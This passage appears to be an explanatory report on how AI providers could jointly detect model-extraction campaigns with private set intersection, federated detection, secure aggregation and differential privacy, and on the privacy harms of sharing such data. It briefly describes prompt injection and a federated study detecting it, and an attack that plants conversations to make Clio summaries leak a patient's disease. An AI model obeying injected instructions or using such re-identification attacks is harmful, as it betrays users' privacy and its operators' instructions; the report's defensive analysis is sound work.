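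A one-way comparison is a better compromise. Cedar enters its suspects, Alder enters all its customers, and only Alder learns the matches. Diffie-Hellman PSI already works this way, since Birch got no result in the worked example unless Alder chose to share it. Cedar would learn nothing by entering companies it wanted as customers, unless Alder visibly acted on a match. The fastest two-party protocols can compare lists of a million items in seconds, so Alder could include every customer.

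This gives Alder, rather than Cedar, the opportunity to cheat. Alder could enter addresses that don't belong to its customers, or even every IPv4 address, and so recover Cedar's whole list of suspects. That would be less harmful than exposing all of Alder's customers, but the people on Cedar's list still deserve protection. Even if both providers are honest, the matches from many comparisons could together reveal more than those from any single comparison.

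Limits on list size would prevent the crudest cheating. If Alder has a million customers, Cedar can refuse a list of 4.3 billion addresses. A limit on the number of comparisons would stop Alder from submitting the same addresses in smaller batches. But Alder could still check 500 chosen names under any practical limit. A strict limit on suspects would also hinder honest reports, since Alibaba's campaign alone reportedly used almost 25,000 accounts.

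Signed inputs are more effective against invented entries. A payment processor could sign a fingerprint of each card used to pay Cedar, and the protocol could reject any card without a signature. Cedar could then enter only cards its customers had used, though the signature wouldn't show that a cardholder had done anything suspicious. No outside company is in a good position to sign network addresses, because the best record of who connected to Cedar is Cedar's own log.

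An auditor could check whether Cedar had grounds for suspicion. Before each comparison, Cedar would give the auditor a code computed from its whole list, so that it couldn't change the entries afterwards. The auditor would then pick some entries at random and ask for the evidence behind them. If 500 of Cedar's 10,000 entries were guesses, checking 60 would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If only five were guesses, the chance would be 3%. Audits can therefore deter mass guessing, but not a few guesses about an important client. The auditor would also see some customers' details, so it would need strict rules of its own.

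A threshold of three offers some protection against these few targeted guesses. Cedar could learn nothing about a chosen company unless two other participants had also entered it. But Mahdavi and colleagues explain that two dishonest participants could enter the same guess and find out whether a third participant had entered it too. In a group of only four, the threshold would also hide every suspect that just two providers had in common.

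## Can providers run a joint detector without pooling their logs?

Private set intersection finds no matches if a campaign uses different addresses and cards at each company. The campaign's behaviour may still reveal it, because many of its accounts do similar work. Federated anomaly detection lets companies detect such behaviour jointly while each keeps its logs on its own machines. They can train one detector together, or run separate tests and combine the results. Banks have tried joint training with some success, though mostly on artificial data. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either method on extraction campaigns at several AI providers.

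### Training one detector from local updates

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar want a detector that scores accounts on features such as prompt volume, working hours and topics. They agree on the features and choose a coordinator. One round of training has four steps.

1. The coordinator sends all three companies the current detector, which is a list of numbers called weights.
2. Each company adjusts the weights to fit the accounts that it has already labelled as colluding or innocent.
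3. Each company sends back its new weights, but no account records.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, giving more influence to companies with more labelled accounts, and uses the result to start the next round.

Suppose one weight measures how suspicious it is for an account to keep asking for step-by-step reasoning. Alder's 600 labelled accounts give a weight of 0.6, Birch's 300 give 0.5 and Cedar's 100 give 0.9. The average, weighted by number of accounts, is 0.6. Without Cedar it would be 0.57, so Cedar's experience of a campaign that relied on such requests hardly changes the joint detector.

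*HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement horizontal, because the companies have different customers but record the same features. Once training ends, each company can run the detector alone. In a vertical arrangement, the companies hold different information about the same customers. For example, the routing service knows who pays for its 300 colluding accounts, while Alder and Cedar receive the prompts those accounts send. A vertical detector needs both kinds of information for every score, so the companies have to keep cooperating after training.

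### Combining the results of local tests

Each company could instead run its own weekly test and send the coordinator a single number. A convenient choice is an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 in weeks without a campaign. A monitor can multiply its e-values from week to week and raise an alarm when the product reaches 100. If there is no campaign, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1%.

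Alder calculates its e-value by comparing this week's test result with those from its own past weeks. The more unusual the result, the higher the e-value. In Khilar's version, one week could multiply the evidence by at most about 9.4, so even obvious campaigns took about three weeks to trigger an alarm.

Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and the routing service get e-values of 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.8 every week. If their ordinary traffic varies independently, the coordinator can multiply the four numbers to get 7.2, and the alarm comes in the third week. Alder alone would need five weeks. But one homework deadline can send students to all four companies at once, and their e-values would then rise together. Averaging the four numbers is safe even then. The average is about 1.8, so the alarm takes eight weeks, which is faster than Cedar's 12 but slower than Alder's five.

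An alarm doesn't say which accounts to investigate. Khilar's hollowed selection finds them by comparing every account with every other, which would seem to require putting all the accounts' data in one place. The algebra permits a shortcut, although Khilar didn't propose or test it. Let $z_a$ be account $a$'s deviation from ordinary use, scaled to length 1. Each company $i$ calculates a table from its own accounts, and the coordinator adds the tables:

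$$M_i = \sum_{a \in i} z_a z_a^{\top}, \qquad M = \sum_i M_i$$

The size of each table depends on the number of features, not the number of accounts. The leading eigenvector of $M$, $v$, is the direction in which accounts most strongly deviate together. The coordinator sends $v$ to the companies, and each calculates $z_a \cdot v$ for its own accounts. These numbers rank the accounts exactly as hollowed selection would on the pooled data. The companies would first have to use the same embedding model and subtract the same average deviation. The routing service, which seldom stores prompts, would have to do its calculations as requests passed through.

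The shortcut doesn't solve Khilar's main problem, which is that when colluders are rare, the strongest shared direction usually belongs to a group of ordinary users. Adding companies brings in more ordinary users as well as more colluders. A campaign that uses Alder's model to solve problems and Cedar's to grade them may not even have a shared direction.

Other methods test only whether two sets of data differ. *A Differentially Private Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2018) covers two data owners and a tester who don't trust each other. Its statistic is related, but not identical, to the maximum mean discrepancy in Liu, Guo and Dong's detector. In *Federated Statistical Analysis*, Becher, Marcus-Kalish and Steinberg (2023) studied tests that work from summaries instead of raw records, as when several medical centres contribute data, and found only a modest loss of statistical efficiency. Alder and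 Cedar could use tests like these to detect that their traffic had changed, but not to identify who had changed it.

Khilar also simulated a more active test, in which the provider slows down a suspected group at random times and checks whether the group's work moves to other accounts. The test caught every simulated campaign that moved its work. Alder and Cedar could try this across companies by sharing little more than a timetable. Alder would slow its suspects, and Cedar would look for accounts that became busier at the same times. But Khilar's test took twelve weeks, and ordinary teams with automatic backup accounts set it off 82 to 98% of the time. False alarms could be just as common across companies, because honest customers also switch models when one is slow.

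### Secure aggregation: learning only the total

The coordinator needs only totals for most of these calculations. Secure aggregation computes these totals without showing the coordinator any company's numbers.

Suppose 12 of Alder's accounts, 7 of Birch's and 5 of Cedar's have used a suspicious prompt template. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One company adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. Alder and Birch choose 30, Alder and Cedar choose 11, and Birch and Cedar choose 8.

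| Company | Count | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 12 | 12 + 30 + 11 | 53 |
| Birch | 7 | 7 − 30 + 8 | −15 |
| Cedar | 5 | 5 − 11 − 8 | −14 |

The coordinator adds 53, −15 and −14 and gets 24, the correct total, because every mask cancels out. Real systems choose masks from an enormous range, so the coordinator can't learn anything about a company's count from its masked number. If Cedar's message were lost, the other two numbers would add up to 38 instead of 19, because the masks they share with Cedar wouldn't cancel out. Practical protocols therefore include a way to recover a missing company's masks.

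The same method works for detector weights and for the tables $M_i$. It also works for multiplying e-values, because the providers can send the logarithms of their e-values, which add up to the logarithm of the product.

### Differential privacy: hiding one account in the total

A total can still expose somebody. If it rises from 24 to 25 on the day one new customer joins, the other companies may guess that this customer was counted. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any single record, usually by adding random noise.

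*Octopus* (2020), which designs a system for lenders to spot people borrowing from several of them at once, gives the standard definition. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A calculation $K$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, adding one account can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

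A common method adds Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero but occasionally much larger. If one account can change a count by at most 1, the noise has a scale of $1/\varepsilon$. With a true total of 24 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the published number would be between 21 and 27 about 95% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the range would be −6 to 54, so the companies could hardly tell whether anyone had used the template. The same noise would barely affect a count of 24,000.

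These figures are for protecting one account. A business with 20 accounts could change the total by 20, so hiding that business's contribution would take 20 times as much noise. The privacy loss also adds up over time, so twelve weekly totals at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 1.2.

Noise matters less in tests on large samples. *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (2023) adds differential privacy to the maximum mean discrepancy test and proves that the test's chance of detecting a real difference still approaches 100% as the samples grow.

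### How much could pooling evidence gain?

Two of Khilar's formulas give an idea of the possible gain. Khilar applied them to a single provider, so extending them to four is an idealised calculation and not an experimental result.

The best possible test needs on average about

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks to detect a campaign. Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $D$ is the average evidence from one week. An assumed value of 0.2 means that a typical week makes a campaign about 1.22 times as likely as before, compared with ordinary traffic. With a 1% false-alarm rate, one provider needs about 23 weeks. Four providers with equal, independent evidence collect 0.8 a week between them and need about 6.

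The other formula concerns a campaign that imitates ordinary traffic as closely as possible. If a share $p$ of ordinary prompts would be useful to the copier, a campaign sending $n$ prompts can add about

$$m = \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

extra useful ones before an ideal monitor can detect it. Khilar measured $p$ as 1.48% for maths prompts. At 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks, $m$ is about 51. If a campaign sent that many prompts to each of four providers, four separate monitors would let through about 206 extra useful prompts. One pooled monitor would let through only about 103, because the number grows with the square root of the traffic.

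Halving the extra prompts would reduce the campaign's total only from about 1,371 useful prompts to 1,268, or by 7.5%. The same volume of ordinary traffic would contain about 1,165 useful prompts anyway, and the campaign could send those safely too.

Both calculations assume that the providers' evidence is independent. Shared deadlines, holidays and news events make that unlikely. If the four weekly scores were normally distributed with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the joint test would take about 14 weeks instead of 6.

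They also assume that every provider has equally good evidence. In the invented campaign, Alder has 1,200 colluding accounts and the routing service has 300, and the accounts may be doing different jobs. In the worst case, only Alder's scores would contain any evidence. If the coordinator added them, with equal weight, to three other scores that were only noise, detection would take about 92 weeks, four times as long as with Alder's test alone. The coordinator could avoid this by giving Alder's score more weight, but it would have to know in advance which company's score to trust.

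The formulas also assume that the campaign continues steadily for long enough to be detected. Zhipu's lasted ten days, so even a six-week detection time would have been too long. Alibaba's lasted for months, which would have given a joint monitor more time. The formulas also require ordinary traffic to stay stable from week to week, but in Khilar's data it drifted. A campaign could also gradually contaminate the records used as a baseline.

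Finally, an ideal monitor has a description of the campaign's traffic and, for the square-root formula, a list of the accounts to watch. Khilar's detectors had neither, and pooling evidence wouldn't identify those accounts.

There is some evidence of weak signals that could be added up over time. Hollowed selection usually ranked weeks with the best-hidden campaign above ordinary weeks, though it almost never raised an alarm. But accounts that Khilar filled with randomly chosen real prompts also ranked high, so part of the signal came from how Khilar built the accounts. Khilar has not yet tested whether adding up these scores over time would catch such a campaign.

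### Tests in finance

Banks have a similar problem, because criminals move money through several institutions and each institution sees only part of the route. The US and UK governments ran a prize competition for privacy-preserving detectors of financial crime and a parallel contest on pandemic forecasting, with a combined prize pool of $1.6 million (White House, 2023).

Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* describes the American competition. Between October 2022 and January 2023, teams built detectors for suspicious payments, using synthetic data from a payment-messaging network and its member banks. Seven teams submitted complete financial-crime systems, and the judges compared each one with a version trained on pooled data. Researchers with full access to the code then had two and a half weeks to try to extract private information from the four finalists' systems.

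All the top teams used differential privacy, and most also used cryptography such as secure aggregation. The winning team, from Rutgers University, reported no significant drop in accuracy compared with its version that used pooled data.

Khan and colleagues later tested their method on data from the competition. Their training set had 810,563 transactions involving ten banks, and about one in 900 was fraudulent. They measured precision, the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent, and recall, which is the same as the true-positive rate. They also measured AUPRC, which summarises both across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

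| Detector | Precision | Recall | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging network's data only | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Federated | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Pooled data | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Federated training achieved about two-thirds of the AUPRC improvement that pooling the logs did. The gain in recall looks larger partly because recall is measured at one fixed threshold.

The improvement came from adding a different kind of data. The messaging network had details of each payment, while the banks had details of the accounts, including flags on suspicious ones. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning that a bank already suspected someone, and companies could also get that benefit by sharing indicators. For AI providers, the closest equivalent would be combining the routing service's payment records with Alder's prompts. The results are less applicable to two developers with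 similar logs. Khan and colleagues haven't yet protected the intermediate data that the parties exchange, which could leak information.

*Project Aurora*, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, gives a less favourable picture of federated training. According to *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the synthetic data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and over 155,000 accounts, with money-laundering patterns hidden among them. Institutions applying fixed rules separately caught at most 25% of the launderers.

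Pooling protected data across borders raised the share of money launderers caught to about 75% and reduced false positives by 80%. Fully federated training caught slightly fewer than the 70% that a partly centralised system caught, and reduced false positives by only 40%. But machine learning at separate institutions had already cut false positives by about 40% and more than doubled the number of launderers caught, so it is unclear how much federated training added. It often missed links between launderers at different institutions, because each institution could analyse only its own transactions. A distributed extraction campaign would create the same kind of links across providers.

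BIS first tried to protect all the data with homomorphic encryption, but the encrypted data was too large to process, even on machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The other tests were easier than real detection work, because every institution recorded the same fields, no data was missing and criminals never changed their methods. In July 2025, BIS was still preparing real-world trials.

Swift, the network banks use for international payment messages, tested a federated model with 13 banks on ten million artificial transactions (Swift, 2025). The model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift didn't publish the false-positive rate, so the federated model may have done better partly because it flagged more payments overall. Swift planned to use real transactions in the next phase.

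*Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (2020) used two days of real, anonymised card transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. But the companies sharing the data were simulated, so the test couldn't show how real competitors would cooperate.

### Research on AI misuse

The closest study for AI services covers prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model ignore its instructions. Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, divided 407 training prompts among three simulated organisations. After ten rounds, the federated detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, as did a detector trained on the pooled data.

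The two perfect scores suggest that the test was too easy to measure how much federation reduces detection performance, as Jayathilaka partly acknowledges. The detector also judged prompts one at a time, which is little help against a campaign whose individual prompts look ordinary. *BinaryShield* addresses sharing between services, but only within a single organisation.

### Differing traffic and unreliable labels

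Joint training would be harder at real AI providers because normal behaviour differs between them. Templated prompts arriving all night may be routine on Birch's cloud platform but unusual on a consumer chatbot. A detector trained on both could misjudge traffic on either. *DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026), which studies federated detection of anomalies in server logs, identifies such differences between sites as a problem. Combining test scores avoids much of this difficulty because each company compares this week's traffic with its own past traffic.

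Training also needs reliable labels, and a provider knows only about the colluders it has caught. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, created an artificial dataset of AI users, including coordinated campaigns, because no public labelled dataset existed. A detector had an AUPRC of 0.993 when measured against the true labels, but only 0.313 against the labels that a provider's safety team would realistically have. Many of its apparent mistakes were therefore errors in the labels. If Alder has labelled undetected colluders as innocent, federated training will teach the other companies' detector to ignore similar accounts.

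### Leaks, sabotage and small groups

BIS warns that an attacker might reconstruct original data from the updates, even if each provider keeps its own logs. For example, if Cedar has labelled only one new account since the last round, its update depends heavily on that account. Secure aggregation would hide Cedar's update from the coordinator, and differential privacy would limit what the combined model reveals.

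Secure aggregation also hides sabotage. In the template example, Cedar could send −34 instead of −14. The total would fall from 24 to 4, and nobody could tell which company had lied. In joint training, a dishonest company could send weights that make the detector ignore a business partner. The companies could require cryptographic proof that each number is within a plausible range, but a false number within that range would still pass.

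With only three participants, the total reveals a lot. Alder can subtract its own 12 from the total of 24 and learn that Birch and Cedar have 12 between them. If Birch tells Alder that its count was 7, Alder knows that Cedar's was 5. With two participants, each would learn the other's count. Secure aggregation protects people much better when a total covers thousands of phones. Differential privacy could protect a group of three or four companies, but the noise might hide a count as small as 24.

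### Secure hardware or a trusted third party

The companies could avoid some of these compromises by comparing their full records inside a trusted execution environment, a section of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading the data inside it. The processor issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. Alder, Birch and Cedar could inspect the program, check that the statement matches it, and then send records encrypted so that only the program could open them. The program would compare all the accounts and send each company a list of its own suspicious accounts.

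Running the detector inside secure hardware would allow every comparison that pooled logs allow, without a person seeing the logs. But the companies would have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Attackers have also extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring side effects, such as how long a calculation takes. If Birch, one of the companies, hosted the machine, its physical access would put it in the best position to try this. The program's results could also reveal information, so the companies would still need to limit what it could report.

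It would be simpler for a trusted, independent body to receive the records, run the detector and report suspects to the companies concerned. Its analysts could investigate odd results, which is difficult when nobody can see the data. Swift planned an intermediate design in which ten institutions would share anonymised data through its secure infrastructure for joint analysis.

| Design | Who can read account data | Can it link accounts at different companies? | Main weakness |
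|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training | Their own provider, unless updates leak | Not directly | Needs good labels and similar traffic |
| Combined test results | Their own provider | Only through shared totals | Events that affect everyone look like evidence |
| Secure hardware | Nobody else, if the hardware works | Yes | Flaws in the processor or program |
| Trusted third party | The third party's staff | Yes | One leak or court order can expose everyone's records |

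The third party might not need complete logs. Khilar's detector mainly uses a numerical fingerprint of each account, so the companies could replace account names with random codes and send fingerprints instead of prompts. The third party could delete the fingerprints after each weekly comparison, and only Alder would know which customer was behind a code on its list. The fingerprints would still describe what each customer asks about, so the companies would have to treat them as sensitive data.

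## How could shared data still identify people?

Private set intersection and secure aggregation hide the data each company puts into a comparison, but not what the result reveals, because the companies need to see the result. Even a short result can identify a person or business to someone who already knows a little about them.

### What one match reveals

Suppose Alder and Cedar use the same payment processor, which gives them both the same code for each card. Every Monday they run the one-way comparison described earlier, in which only Alder learns which of its customers' cards are on Cedar's list of suspects. One of Alder's customers is a small translation firm that always pays with the same card.

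| Comparison | Does the firm's card match? | What Alder can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | No | The firm doesn't use Cedar, or Cedar doesn't suspect it |
| 16 November | Yes | The firm uses Cedar, which probably began to suspect it in the past week |
| 30 November | No | Cedar has cleared the firm, or the firm has left or changed its card |

The encryption worked, but Alder has still learned that its customer also buys from a competitor. If Cedar had entered all its customers instead of only its suspects, the first match would show roughly when the firm signed up. Alder's sales staff could use that date to time a discount offer.

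Revealing only the number of matches can still expose an individual customer, as *AnonPSI* (2023) warns. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes adding dummy entries, some of which match, to obscure the exact total. Padding would suit two companies that only want to know whether they face the same campaign, but it wouldn't protect the translation firm, because Alder needs to know which of its customers matched.

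Separate disclosures can also reveal more together than either does alone. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) describes how to exploit this in overlapping anonymised datasets. Suppose one summary puts a man in a group whose members asked about asthma, diabetes or epilepsy, and another puts him in a group whose members asked about epilepsy, gout or migraine. Anyone who knows he is in both groups can conclude that he asked about epilepsy.

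### Rare attributes and small groups

A description can identify someone without containing a name. If one in 200 of Alder's million customers is in Portugal, one in 50 of those uses a certain coding tool, and one in 100 of those asks about ship engines, the three facts together describe about one customer. A behavioural summary of a campaign might contain all three.

Until recently, an investigator would have needed hours to identify that customer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used AI agents that could search the web to identify people from their posts. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an agent who the person was. The agent correctly identified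 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on interviews with 125 scientists, using transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain. Even so, a provider that removes the names from suspicious conversations and sends them to a competitor could still reveal who the users are.

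In a larger test, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised what each person had revealed, a search picked the 100 most similar accounts, and stronger models chose the best match or gave no answer. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

These rates probably overstate the risk to careful users, because people who publicly link their accounts may also reveal more in their posts. The risk also depends heavily on how much someone has written. When the researchers tried to match people by the films they discussed in different Reddit communities, they identified 3.1% of those with one film in common and 48.1% of those with at least ten, at 90% precision.

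Small groups need protection as well as individuals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) counts it as a privacy harm to reveal something sensitive about the members of one local congregation, or a recognisable company's unannounced plans. It sets no fixed minimum size for a safe group. Narrowing a finding to twenty people does little harm if they like swimming, but could do a lot if they want advice on ending a relationship.

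### Recognising people by how they write

Deleting an account's name and address from its prompts may not make them anonymous either. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. Half the prompts were shorter than about 100 characters. After training on 16 prompts per person, their system picked the right author of a new prompt from among over 800 people 64.2% of the time. Word choice identified people better than the meaning of their prompts did.

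That result comes from an easy version of the task, in which the author was always on the list. When the system had to decide whether an author was on the list, even the best version missed about 38% of the authors who were and wrongly matched about 38% of those who weren't. The filters that Patel and colleagues describe also don't remove repeated prompts, so some users may have been easy to recognise because they kept pasting the same text.

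In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) imagined a provider that had users' earlier conversations under their names, then received later ones through a service that hid who sent them. They turned each conversation into an embedding and matched each later one to the most similar earlier one. They removed most duplicates and allowed for unknown authors.

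Among about 30 programmers using coding agents, the method correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of those with a known history. Among 500 to 1,500 WildChat users, the figure was at most about 10%. In both cases, the method also linked 10% of the people without a known history to someone else. At that rate, a provider that tested 10,000 such people would link about 1,000 of them to the wrong person.

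Rewriting the prompts gave mixed protection. Full paraphrasing cut the success rate of Patel and colleagues' system from 64.2% to 42.9%, but Pham and colleagues found that rewriting tools made almost no difference to theirs, probably because their method relies on what people discuss. A programmer who works on the same unusual project every week can be recognised even when the prompts are reworded.

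Pham and colleagues also grouped anonymous conversations by author, with moderate success, without knowing who wrote them. This is close to Alder's goal of grouping colluding accounts. A detector that can link two accounts to one campaign may also be able to link a person's work and private accounts.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Sharing embeddings instead of prompts may not avoid these problems, because software can often turn an embedding back into text. It guesses a sentence, computes the guess's embedding, compares this with the target and corrects the guess, repeating until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

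In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained such a system for three embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind. Training for OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. The table shows how often the system recovered the text exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
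|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Health prompts may have been easier to recover because many follow a set form, such as "What are the symptoms of...", so the result doesn't show that medical text is easier to recover in general. Short pieces of code were the hardest to recover. Elaasar and Lopes trained each system only once and didn't test long prompts. Many wrong guesses were still close in meaning to the original, which can be enough to reveal an illness.

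According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every attack of this kind needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Companies that run a joint detector would all have that access, because they would share one embedding model. An attacker also may not need days of training. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovered the main meaning of texts without a separate system for each embedding model.

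Keeping the embedding model secret may not be enough to protect the text behind shared embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports translating one model's embeddings into another's and recovering some information about emails and tweets from the result. The test was lenient, since a model judged only whether the recovered text leaked anything at all about the original.

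Khilar's detector blends many prompts into one fingerprint per account, which should be harder to reverse than the embedding of a single prompt. The protection would be weakest for accounts that had sent only one or two prompts, so a trusted third party that collected fingerprints should exclude those accounts.

### Other people's data inside a campaign

Sharing the messages from an extraction campaign can expose many bystanders if the campaign relays real customers' requests, because those customers wrote the messages. In most kinds of cybercrime, investigators can share an attacker's messages without exposing many bystanders.

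Anthropic's September report gives several examples of users revealing confidential information in their requests. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company used what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model and revealed internal code and working login credentials from several companies. An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek internal documents that included the full specifications of the employer's main AI programme. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed these requests on to Claude.

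Some of the people exposed had never used an AI model. One Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. If Anthropic had sent that conversation to other developers as evidence of extraction, it would have spread the surveillance record of someone who had no part in the campaign.

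Sending such transcripts to three other companies would create three more places where a password or a medical question could leak. It would also compound the original wrong, since the relay's customers had not agreed to any of it. Anthropic reports that transfer station operators often save users' conversations and sell them without consent, so some people who buy access through them are in the same position.

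Automatic redaction does not reliably remove personal information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, asked small models to summarise 100 invented medical conversations without including personal information. Claude Haiku 3, an old model, left the patient's disease in 49% of the summaries and gender in 53%. Newer models may do better, but a provider would have to remove nearly everything from a transcript to make it safe, and would then have little reason to share it.

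### How a list of suspects could acquire other uses

Function creep is the gradual use of data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it. A list built to stop extraction would be unusually prone to function creep, because many signs of a campaign are also signs of a person who needs to hide. People in either group may use a proxy, a disposable email address and a payment method that doesn't reveal their name.

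Some people have to use a proxy to reach an AI model at all. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and it can require proof of identity when an account seems to be operating from one of them. An Iranian journalist who uses Claude through a proxy is breaking Anthropic's rules but isn't copying its model. If the journalist's address reached a shared list, a hacker working for the Iranian government could find it there.

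Other people use proxies for privacy in countries where the models are available. Pham and colleagues describe commercial services that remove customers' identities before forwarding their prompts. These services can look much like transfer stations to a developer, because both send many people's requests from one source. A detector that couldn't tell the two apart would gradually build a list of people who value their privacy.

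The list's purpose could expand in small steps, each with a plausible reason. Providers might first add accounts linked to fraud, then accounts linked to propaganda, then anyone whose requests seem politically sensitive. A government that received the list to investigate Chinese labs might later compare it with visa applications. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use automated identification to find dissidents, journalists and activists who write under pseudonyms. A shared list would give those governments a much smaller set of accounts to start with.

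Security is a serious reason to give providers and governments more access to data. Anthropic argues that in advanced biology, the same request can help someone develop a new medicine or a toxic agent, and a filter can't tell which from the text. It wants evidence about the user's institution and enough stored data to notice misuse. It also says that providers can see threats that governments can't, and that an early warning could give officials time to act.

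Wider access can also help people threatened by surveillance. Anthropic discovered that customers were using Claude to build systems for monitoring dissidents, and disrupted them. To do so, it had to examine what those customers were doing.

But the same report shows that such a search can include many uninvolved people. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic examined these scientists' activity because of where they worked, and few people would want their names on a list shared with intelligence agencies.

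The argument from biology therefore supports reporting a specific, dangerous case to the authorities after a person has reviewed it. It offers much less support for giving the government access to a standing list of suspected copiers, most of whom have done commercial harm at worst. Separate channels would let providers report dangerous cases without giving the government access to that list.

### Clio: summarising use without reading chats

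Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is one attempt to learn from conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries by their embeddings.
3. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
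5. A final model removes any description that still contains private information.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio sorted 94% into the right broad topics.

Clio has also found misuse spread across many accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. It also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude. Because it groups conversations by meaning, it caught some activity that a search for identical text would have missed.

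These successes came from a less private version, however. For safety work, Tamkin and colleagues turn off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A provider can't ban an account if its system is designed to prevent anyone from identifying it. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises to look only at broad patterns and not to analyse any specific customer, but that promise applies only to the research version. Anthropic limits the safety version to a few staff and doesn't ban accounts on Clio's results alone.

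Even the research version may leak private information. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy containing 1,000 real chats and an invented patient's conversation. They knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. They added 49 conversations designed to be grouped with the patient's and to make the system include the disease in its description of the group. With Claude models running the system, they named the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when they guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone.

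A more cautious version of the attack answered in only 17% of cases but was always right. In a dataset of 100,000 chats, it worked on just 2% of patients, even when the attackers knew five symptoms. The final privacy check approved all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. A system with differential privacy resisted the attack much better, but its summaries were less useful.

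Anthropic considers the attack impractical. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious groups already send Claude millions of conversations. Anthropic's outside studies excluded API traffic, which keeps out many extraction campaigns, but campaigns also buy ordinary subscriptions.

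Providers could share descriptions from the research version as general warnings, for example about a sudden rise in requests to translate hidden reasoning, but they would still need another way to find the accounts. The descriptions can also be wrong, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

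### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal fields | Combining several ordinary facts to single someone out | Identification from one strong field, such as a card |
| Short retention | Old records leaking, or a long history building up | Copies that a recipient has already made |
| Purpose limits | Use by a member's sales staff or for unrelated investigations | Court orders, hackers and members who break the rules |
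| Templates instead of transcripts | Exposure of what a relay's customers wrote | Identifying a business by its own unusual template |
| Query logs | Repeated or excessive comparisons going unnoticed | Harm done before anyone checks the log |
| Outside audit | Weaknesses that the operator missed or ignored | Attacks that the auditor was not asked to consider |

Minimal fields and templates protect users most, because nobody can leak or demand data that Cedar never sent. Clio's designers, for example, left out analysis by location. In the ship-engine example, removing only the country would increase the number of matching customers from one to about 200, if the other facts were equally common elsewhere.

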